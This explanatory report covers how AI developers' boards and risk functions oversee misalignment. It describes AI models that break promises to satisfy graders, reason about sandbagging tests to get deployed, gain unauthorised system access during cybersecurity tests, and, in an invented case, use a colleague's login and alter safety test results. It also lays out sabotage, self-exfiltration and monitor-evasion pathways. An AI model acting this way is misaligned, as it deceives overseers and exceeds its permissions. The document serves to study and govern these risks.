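# How AI developers' boards oversee the risk that their systems pursue unintended goals

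## What is a board being asked to oversee when AI systems may pursue unintended goals?

Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits by which people direct a company and hold its managers to account. At companies that build advanced AI, it has had to cover an unusual risk called misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. This most concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. Misalignment began as a research problem, but it becomes a problem for directors when someone has to decide whether a possibly misaligned model should be trained further, used by staff or released to the public, and someone else has to make sure that the decision is a good one.

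### Who decides what in a company

A board of directors is a small group of people, usually elected by the shareholders, who have authority over a company's managers. Many large American companies are incorporated in the state of Delaware, whose *General Corporation Law* requires a company's board either to manage the business or to direct those who do. Boards of large companies nearly always do the latter. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for lay readers, the board is responsible for long-term plans and for hiring and firing executives, but directors must rely on subordinates for much of the rest.

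Those subordinates are the senior management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives who run the company from day to day. At an AI developer, they usually decide what to train and when to release it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that AI systems now do much of the developers' research work, but that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. It lists these decision-makers as chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for safety policies, and safety committees.

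A board's role is to set general limits on risk, and managers work within them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that writes standards for companies and governments, says in its 2023 principles of corporate governance that boards should specify "the types and degree of risk that a company is willing to accept".

Boards delegate some of their work to committees, each made up of a few directors who follow one subject closely. An audit committee oversees the accounts and internal controls, and some companies, especially banks, also have a risk committee. The OECD says that committees monitor and advise, and that the whole board remains responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise. It also calls for enough independent directors, meaning people who do not work for the company and have no close financial or family ties to it or its managers. They are most useful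 where managers' interests may differ from the company's, as with executive pay. Delaying a profitable model seems to be another such case, since the managers who would have to order the delay may also have promised the launch.

This arrangement is weak because outside directors know less than managers do, and much of what they know comes from managers. The OECD's remedies include direct access to the internal auditor and the head of risk, and independent advice at the company's expense. It also says directors should know the shortcomings of any complex risk models the company relies on. *The Delaware Way* says directors should read critically what they receive. This advice works best when managers understand how their product behaves, which they may not when the product is an AI model.

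### A model that works for the score

Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, through training. In reinforcement learning, a training method that all the main developers use heavily, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer wants working software or an honest answer, but the training procedure uses only the score. In a well-known small example, a game-playing agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and it continued to do so when researchers moved the coin.

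A more capable model can learn the subtler strategy of working out what the grader rewards and delivering that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives a simple example in a blog post on the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

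Cases like that are anecdotes, and measuring the tendency is hard, because a model that serves its developer and a model that serves its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They took two copies of the same model and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain habit while the developer prefers its opposite. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the researchers compared them:

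gap = R(grader wants f, developer wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, developer wants f)

Here f is the habit and R is the share of a copy's answers that show it. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The two-sided design matters because a model told only that graders like f might infer that users like it too, and adopt f to help them. Most of the habits were trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Neither choice is better, so a shift shows only whose wishes the model is following.

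The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies from successive stages of training) of OpenAI's o3 model, all from a run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew during training relative to that of users, developers or an invented EU law. The relative influence of two parties changed comparatively little when neither was the grader.

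The next test was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and was then given a task it could finish only with that tool. The figures are the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
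|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's ordinary rate before it had read any invented documents. Learning that honesty would score points changed its behavior. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one known party. It mostly identified the right party, though it did poorly with the model trained to please users. On a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified version. But the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one model family on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints were not the version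 of o3 that the public used. A director can treat it as good evidence that this kind of training can produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in the models now in service.

### From misalignment to loss of control

A model that breaks a promise about a file editor is a nuisance, but the larger fear is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 researchers and officials discussed in May 2026, covers both cases where people gradually cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it.

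A board has reason to distinguish misalignment from loss of control, because safeguards may still contain a misaligned system, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, divides the danger into what a system can do, what it tends to do, and where people deploy it. Deployment includes how critical the setting is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's tendencies, but its access and permissions are ordinary management decisions, and a board can ask who made them.

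Companies test a model to learn its tendencies before they rely on it, but its behaviour may be unrepresentative if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces passages of o3's written reasoning in which the model raises the possibility that its task is a test. In one of them, it considers deliberately doing badly so that it will be deployed. Researchers disagree about how much such passages show. Uuk and colleagues reviewed studies of models available up to mid-2025 and judged that the evidence weighed slightly against situational awareness, the broader ability to use facts about oneself and one's circumstances, partly because a model may simply be repeating things it memorised. But Pistillo and colleagues cite a more recent case in which standard alignment tests could not distinguish production models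 from one that had been deliberately trained to be misaligned.

The reward-seeking study shows that clean test results have at least two possible explanations. The model may have the goals its developer intended, or it may pursue only a high score and behave well when it infers that good behaviour is being scored. A director who sees only the pass rate cannot tell which kind of model the company has.

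Developers use their strongest models inside the company first, to write code and run experiments. This internal deployment, meaning use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often begins before any public release, so a board that approves only launches may review a model after it is already in use. Stix and Pistillo (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems would appear first in internal deployment. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues take from the company.

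*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, which gave a limited group of staff a model built for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had considered internal deployments and frontier training runs its highest-risk work. Both can begin before a public release, so a board that votes only on releases would consider these risks late. Outsiders see little of this work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicines, where a US company must give the regulator its trial plans before testing begins. When an AI model misbehaves in public, users complain and the developer often fixes it. Inside the company, there may be no one to complain except the staff, which leaves the board as one of the few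 bodies with both the standing to ask about problems and the authority to intervene.

### How large is the risk?

Nobody has a record for loss of control comparable to an airline's count of incidents per million flights. Pistillo and colleagues describe a first series of real-world incidents in 2026, all of which began in internal deployment. They class these incidents as "bounded", meaning serious but still possible to contain. There is no record of unbounded incidents, and it would not be sensible to wait for one in order to learn about the risk.

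Laboratory studies have to fill the gap, but they do so poorly. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 of them on whether each test measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored well on the last criterion. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous abilities ever will, since a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape would give it a real chance to do so. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a probability or as a finding that the risk is small.

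Estimates of this risk therefore rest on judgement. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He reasoned that AI may soon automate AI research and speed it up enormously, while developers continue to train agents to get as much reward as they can. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply that the risk rises to roughly 6% in each of the second and third years. This calculation is more precise than his estimates justify, since he calls them a way of stating "my subjective beliefs" and disclaims any model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

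Others see much less risk than he does, or much more. In February, before the year's incidents, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). In October, former industry insiders told the New York City Council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). At the same hearing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was. In one survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers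 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

Given the stakes, even a probability of a few per cent would justify putting the subject on the board's agenda, so a director does not have to choose among these views first. But the board cannot use any of the estimates to decide whether to deploy a particular model next week, because no one knows how much that week's test results should change them.

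### From a worry to a duty

For that, the company has to turn the general worry into something that a named person must act on. The work has seven links, and reward-seeking can serve as the example throughout (the figures are invented):

1. Concern: training may teach a model to pursue its grader's approval over its developer's wishes.
2. Threat model, a step-by-step account of how the concern leads to harm. Such a model, at work inside the company, falsifies the safety tests of its successor because passing results score well, and the company then relies on a successor it has not really tested.
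3. Measurable claim: when researchers change what the model believes its grader rewards, its rate of broken promises moves by less than ten percentage points.
4. Threshold: at ten points or more, internal use stops until the company has added safeguards. The company fixes the number before it sees the result.
5. Decision right. A named executive can order the stop, and only a named board committee can lift it.
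6. Report: the directors receive the result, its known weaknesses and any dissent among the staff, in time to do something about them.
7. Independent check: someone who does not answer to the managers in charge of the model confirms that the test took place and measured what the report claims.

If any link is missing, a company can know about the danger, and even measure it, while no one is obliged to act and directors cannot tell whether anyone did.

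## How does a technical concern become something directors can decide on?

The ten-point threshold in the reward-seeking example was arbitrary, but a real company needs a reason for its number. One way to find one is to work backwards from the harm. Managers describe how the harm could happen, the board decides how much risk of that harm the company will accept, and staff calculate what results their tests and safeguards must achieve for the risk to stay below that level.

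### Setting a tolerance

The threat model comes first because it determines which harms every later calculation includes. Suppose a developer has AI agents doing engineering work on its own systems. One of them might copy the model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to an outside computer, or quietly alter the results of a safety test. The company could class both as serious unauthorised actions and leave out smaller mishaps, such as an agent deleting the wrong file.

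Then the board sets a risk tolerance, the most risk the company says it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the developers' published policies, treats a tolerance as two quantities, the probability of a harm and its severity. "We take safety seriously" doesn't meet that standard because it specifies neither. A commitment to no serious incidents isn't much better, because the company would have to switch off its agents to honor it.

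A tolerance is still too abstract for the people who run the tests. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) translates it into thresholds on two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, such as how often it attempts something forbidden. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of those attempts that monitoring misses. For a given tolerance, a more dangerous model needs better safeguards, so each threshold on the risk indicator is paired with a minimum standard of control. Under the framework, a company that cannot meet that standard must pause development until it can.

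They also point out that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks. In practice, a developer therefore stays within its risk tolerance mainly by limiting its models' capabilities, which it is probably very reluctant to do.

The hard part is the reasoning that links the indicators to real harm, which is called the risk model. A director can't interpret a score of 60% on a test of hacking skill until someone explains what a model with that score could do to a real company. Campos and colleagues, who use the term, suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing one another's answers. The experts would pick test tasks that correspond to a specific level of real-world danger, and the model's results on those tasks would serve as the risk indicator. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly says that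 a developer should be able to show why meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A company's board will tolerate 0.1 serious unauthorised actions a year, or one every ten years on average. Its agents make 1,000,000 runs a year, where a run is one task from start to finish. Tests suggest that an agent attempts a serious unauthorised action in one run out of 100,000. Monitoring stops every attempt it catches, so the only actions that count against the tolerance are the ones it misses:

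missed actions a year = runs a year × attempt rate × miss rate

The first two terms give 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 attempts a year. To keep missed actions to 0.1 a year, monitoring may miss at most 0.1 ÷ 10, or 1%, of attempts. The attempt rate is the risk indicator here, and the miss rate is the control indicator. If the attempt rate doubled, the permitted miss rate would halve.

The company now has to show that its monitoring misses no more than 1%. It cannot wait for real attempts, which come about ten times a year, so its staff stage 300 of them, and monitoring catches every one. That doesn't prove a miss rate of zero, since a slightly leaky system could also have a lucky streak. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching one attempt is 1 − m, and the chance of catching 300 in a row is (1 − m)^300. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the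 one at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)^300 = 0.05

300 × ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m ≈ 3/300 = 1%, which just meets the company's target. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The result only just meets the 1% threshold. If monitoring had missed one staged attempt, the upper limit would have risen to about 1.6%, and the staff would have needed roughly 475 attempts in total, with no further miss, to bring it back under 1%. The attempt rate also needs evidence, and far more of it. To establish by the same rule that agents attempt such actions in no more than one run out of 100,000, the company would have to observe 300,000 realistic test runs without a single attempt.

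### How good test results can mislead a board

The rule of three assumes that the staged attempts resemble the real ones. Suppose that 5% of the agents' runs take place on unmonitored systems, perhaps because a team set up a new research cluster in a hurry. The test result is unchanged, because the staff staged all their attempts on monitored systems. But of the ten real attempts a year, an average of 0.5 now go unmonitored, and monitoring misses 1% of the other 9.5. The expected number of missed attempts is 0.5 + 0.095, or about 0.6 a year, which is six times the tolerance.

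In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a further set of transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but a board that saw only the first result would have had the wrong number of incidents and no way to know it.

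The second problem is evaluation awareness, which can make tests understate how often a model will misbehave in real use. Suppose the true rate of attempts is ten times the measured rate, or one in 10,000. The agents then make 100 attempts a year, and monitoring that misses 1% of them lets one through each year.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Missed actions a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
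|---|---|---|---|
| What the company believes | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 5% of runs are unmonitored | 10 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Tests reveal a tenth of the propensity | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| Both problems at once | 100 | 6 | over 99% |

The directors would receive identical test results in all four situations.

Nobody seems to know how realistic the assumption of nine tenths is, and the published figures don't settle it. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts, it found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. A model that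 suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because it thinks nothing is real.

The missing figure matters more than the published one. Suppose that a model behaved perfectly in the 43% of tests where its awareness shaped a choice, and behaved in the rest as it would at work. The tests would then understate its attempt rate by a factor of 1/0.57, or about 1.75, and the worked example would come out at 0.18 missed actions a year, slightly over the tolerance. For the factor to reach ten, the awareness would have to be concentrated in exactly the tests where the model would otherwise misbehave. That could happen, since a scenario built to tempt a model may well look like a test. A board should therefore ask how much the model's behavior changes when it suspects a test, as well as how often it changes.

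### From numbers to an argument

Besides the two indicators, directors need reasons to believe that the indicators describe the model in use. A safety case supplies these reasons. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines it as a report that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context", and notes that aviation and nuclear power already use such reports. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add the word "defensible", so the argument should also withstand criticism.

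In the worked example, the main claim would be that a year of internal use will lead to no more than 0.1 missed actions. That claim depends on at least four others: the agents attempt such actions no more often at work than in tests, monitoring covers every run, it misses no more than 1% of attempts, and it stops the ones it catches before they do harm. The 300 staged attempts support only the claim about the miss rate. Writing the argument out makes it hard to overlook the lack of evidence for the other claims.

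Because the case covers only "a given operational context," somebody has to make a new one if managers give the agents new permissions or ten times as much work.

### Anthropic's argument that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic publishes its reasoning in risk reports, periodic documents in which a developer sets out the risks of its models and its reasons for proceeding. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of July 15. It covers the dangers of misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

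In this threat model, an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, which makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model might do deliberately weak work on safety research (sandbagging) or sabotage particular pieces of it. It might plant back doors in code for later misaligned models to use, or poison the data Anthropic trains them on. It might copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

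This definition excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it leaves out too much. In his reading, most of the harm in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, but it still corrupted part of the training process. This objection matters especially to boards because a "low" rating covers only the harms inside the definition.

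Anthropic splits the risk from the eight pathways into three kinds of misalignment. The first is misalignment it already knows about. The second is severe, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, meaning it appears across a broad range of situations. The third is also severe and unknown but context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The table follows the reconstruction of the argument in *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

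| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards would not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not given | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

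Two further claims cover the remaining risks. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so pathways outside the list add little risk. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, which is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that the models do badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. The fact that nobody has caught a model in serious sabotage is good evidence that there has been none if Claim 1 is true, but very weak evidence if it is false. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail if Claim 1 were false.

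Claim 3, that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, shows how the argument builds up. Anthropic gives four reasons, each weaker than the conclusion:

- Experience with its earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
- When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle, which makes it "somewhat unlikely" that staff have overlooked a natural case.
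- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training of these models produced it.
- The results of the alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits, make it "unlikely".

Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only to the extent that they could fail separately, and these share a weakness. The experience with earlier models is evidence only if those models could not hide what they were doing, which is Claim 1 again. The alignment assessment is evidence only if recognising the tests is not what made the models behave well. Anthropic believes evaluation awareness only partly weakens its assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it could weaken the assessment considerably, and more so if the model is dangerous, since a dangerous model has the most reason to hide. The reward-seeking research gives his view some support, because a model that tries to satisfy its grader would do well on any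 assessment it recognised.

Claim 4 has the same structure, but the evidence is weaker and Anthropic is less confident of it. Part of the argument is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and present models are not capable enough to do so. Mowshowitz observes that the context in "context-dependent" could be any situation the model confidently classifies as not a test. Such a model might behave badly in much of its real work and still appear to have only a rare fault.

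Claim 5 is about detecting a model's harmful actions as they happen. For harms that Anthropic could still reverse, it depends on a series of probable events. A model that meant to do serious harm would probably have to try many times, many of the attempts would be within reach of monitoring, monitoring would probably detect at least one, and staff would then step in. This is a less strict standard than the worked example, which counts each missed action as a failure. If monitoring had an even chance of catching each attempt, ten independent attempts would all escape detection only about once in a thousand times. But attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent, because a model that has found a gap in monitoring can keep using it, and ten attempts are then hardly more likely to expose it than one. Mowshowitz also questions whether staff would recognise the warning, given that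 they already see and tolerate some minor misbehaviour.

For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 6). Mowshowitz disputes even that, arguing that such misalignment would already have got past everything meant to detect it. He seems right that the safeguards would be weakest in this case, so the argument depends heavily on Claim 3.

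Anthropic acknowledges four limitations. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to detect and more damaging than it expects. When it published the report, Anthropic also had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

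Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is "low", one step above its previous rating of "very low". It raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the reason, "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", and Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The change was sensible. The incidents caused no catastrophe, but they are evidence about Claim 1 and Claim 5 because Anthropic found the first three only when it went back through old transcripts after the trouble at OpenAI. Mowshowitz, despite his objections, also settles on "low".

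The LessWrong post calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy" and notes how often they rest on a best guess or the absence of bad news. The criticism is fair, though it is easier to make because Anthropic numbered and published its claims. A director who has read the report knows to question Claim 1.

### What outside reviewers made of it

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found the evidence on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was harsher. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the same model posed very little risk of automating research, because it relied mainly on a survey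 of 16 staff.

After the August report, METR examined automated research again, this time with access to a private version of the report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR were both well informed and agreed about the danger, yet they disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed, which suggests that it left too much room for interpretation.

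The misalignment argument got a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic described, but could not check that the description was accurate. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers say it redacted nothing, and that they made small revisions after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR did question the methodology.

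Anthropic doesn't seem to have publicly answered METR's criticisms. It has since announced wider access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms next time. But directors could not treat the outside review of the August report as a check on the facts behind Claim 1. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. According to Mowshowitz, that review included one of his own concerns, that training may have shaped the models to do well on the alignment assessment. The concern is worth including in the report, but Claude's review should not count as independent scrutiny.

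### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Anthropic's report describes models that already exist, whereas OpenAI's proposal applies during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model can learn to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal.

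卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the documentation has to cover how the training avoids teaching bad behaviour, how the company confines the model while it trains, and how it monitors the model. For the first of these, staff are to look for flawed training tasks that a model could cheat on, and to track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts to them.

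Another staff member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and separately estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, can see the documents, and auditors are to have enough access to check them. If someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to immediately pause every run that depends on the case.

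The dissent report may be the most useful part for directors. The people who write a safety case usually want the run to go ahead, and a director without technical training will have trouble finding the weak step in their argument. A colleague assigned to find it can do much of that work, provided the objections reach the board intact. As Bu describes the guidelines, the decision depends on whether any of a few senior people objects, not on a numerical tolerance. The leaders can therefore stop a run quickly, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether they applied the same standard in September and December.

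OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says a case for an AI model cannot yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. Aircraft engineers have long experience with similar parts, but someone writing a case for a training run has to argue about a model that does not exist yet, partly using evidence from a predecessor that may have lacked the new model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic describes the same difficulty in its second limitation, that tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

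The modest wording is honest, but it means a company can call something an aspiration for years while approving runs on whatever documents it has. OpenAI has since made some progress. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. A board that receives one of these cases should still ask where it falls short of the aviation standard and what the company is doing in the meantime to compensate.

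### Are the numbers worth having?

Many people who work on AI risk distrust calculations like the one in the worked example. The attempt rate is extrapolated from tests and the tolerance is a judgement, but multiplying them produces a figure that looks more rigorous than either. Busy directors may see "0.1 a year" and stop asking questions. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's breakdown of risk into chance, harm and unprevented share. He accepts that it is true by definition, but doesn't know how anyone would measure the parts or use the total. Such figures are also fragile, since two ordinary mistakes in the worked example moved the answer from 0.1 to 6.

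A company that approves a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down. If it hasn't, no one can argue that the level is too high or notice when it rises. Describing the level in words only partly solves this, because a director who learns that the risk has gone from "very low" to "low" cannot tell whether it has doubled or grown a hundredfold. A company can still change a written threshold, but the board can see the change and ask why. Anthropic revised two of its own thresholds in the August report, and Mowshowitz expects that any leading developer whose model crossed a threshold in some apparently harmless way would find a reason to move it.

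The reply seems the stronger of the two, as long as directors use the numbers to test a decision and don't mistake them for forecasts. The example's estimate of 0.1 missed actions a year won't be exact, but directors can use the calculation to see how wrong an assumption would have to be to change their decision. Here, a small error would be enough. If directors want protection against tests that reveal only a tenth of a model's propensity, the company would need monitoring that misses no more than 0.1% of attempts. Showing that it does would take 3,000 staged attempts without a miss.

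The same arithmetic gives the board specific options to vote on. Suppose that a week before the agents are due to start, the head of safety reports that 5% of runs will be unmonitored. The expected figure is then 0.6 a year, against a tolerance of 0.1. The directors could delay the start until monitoring covers every run. They could start with about 168,000 runs a year instead of a million, which brings the expected figure down to 0.1. They could allow the full number but deny unmonitored agents the permissions they would need to do serious harm. Or they could decide that the work is worth the extra risk, raise the tolerance to 0.6, and record their reasons in the minutes.

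## Who reports to the board, and who checks what it is told?

In the last example, the head of safety told the directors a week before the start that 5% of runs would be unmonitored. A real board can't count on being told, or on being told in time. The head of safety may not have heard about the new research cluster, or may work for the executive who promised the start date. Large companies therefore set up more than one way for bad news to reach the board. They usually use the three lines model, which divides the work between the people who take a risk, those who oversee it, and independent auditors who report to the board.

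### Who does what

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes the model, and most listed companies use it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests how an AI developer could apply it, roughly as follows.

| Job | Who does it | Head | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the model and manage its risks | Research and product teams | Head of research | Chief executive |
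| Monitor and challenge those teams | Risk, technical safety, security, legal and compliance staff | Chief risk officer | The board or its risk committee |
| Check that the controls work | Internal audit | Chief audit executive | The board or its audit committee |

The chief risk officer and the audit chief both report to the board on the same risk. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) explains that the risk officer reports how large the risk is, and the audit chief tells the board how far to trust that report. In the worked example, the risk officer would report 0.1 missed actions a year, and the audit chief would point out that this figure leaves out a cluster. Auditors can do this because they take no part in the daily work and so have no decisions of their own to defend.

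*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared 12 AI developers in December 2025 and found that none had a central function coordinating all its risk management. Seven scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post dedicated to its safety policy, but the assessors could not tell whether the officer made the decisions or challenged them, which matters because someone who does both is checking their own work.

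### From an engineer to the committee

This invented case illustrates how the model should handle a finding. An engineer looks into why a job finished early and discovers that an AI agent, asked to speed up some tests, used a colleague's login to run them on a cluster it had no permission to use. Nothing broke, and the easiest response is to change the password and carry on. The company therefore needs a rule that whenever an agent uses access nobody gave it, the engineer must stop the run, save the logs and tell the risk function the same day.

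The risk staff then search three months of transcripts for similar cases and find four. In one, the agent had altered the results of a safety test, which counts as a serious unauthorised action under the company's threat model. The company had estimated an average of one such action every ten years. If that were right, the chance of seeing one in any three months would be about 2.5%, so the estimate is probably too low.

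The chief risk officer takes the agents off the cluster, tells the chief executive and calls the chair of the board's risk committee. A written report follows within days, covering what the agents did, the 2.5% calculation and what the risk staff still don't know. The head of research attaches a note arguing that the agents merely misread an instruction. The directors decide to keep the agents off the cluster until monitoring covers it.

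Internal audit then checks whether the search could have found every case. The auditors learn that the cluster kept its logs for only three weeks, so the real number of cases may be higher. Without this check, the committee would have received an honest report with an unreliable number. Such errors are easy to make, and Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts missed an incident.

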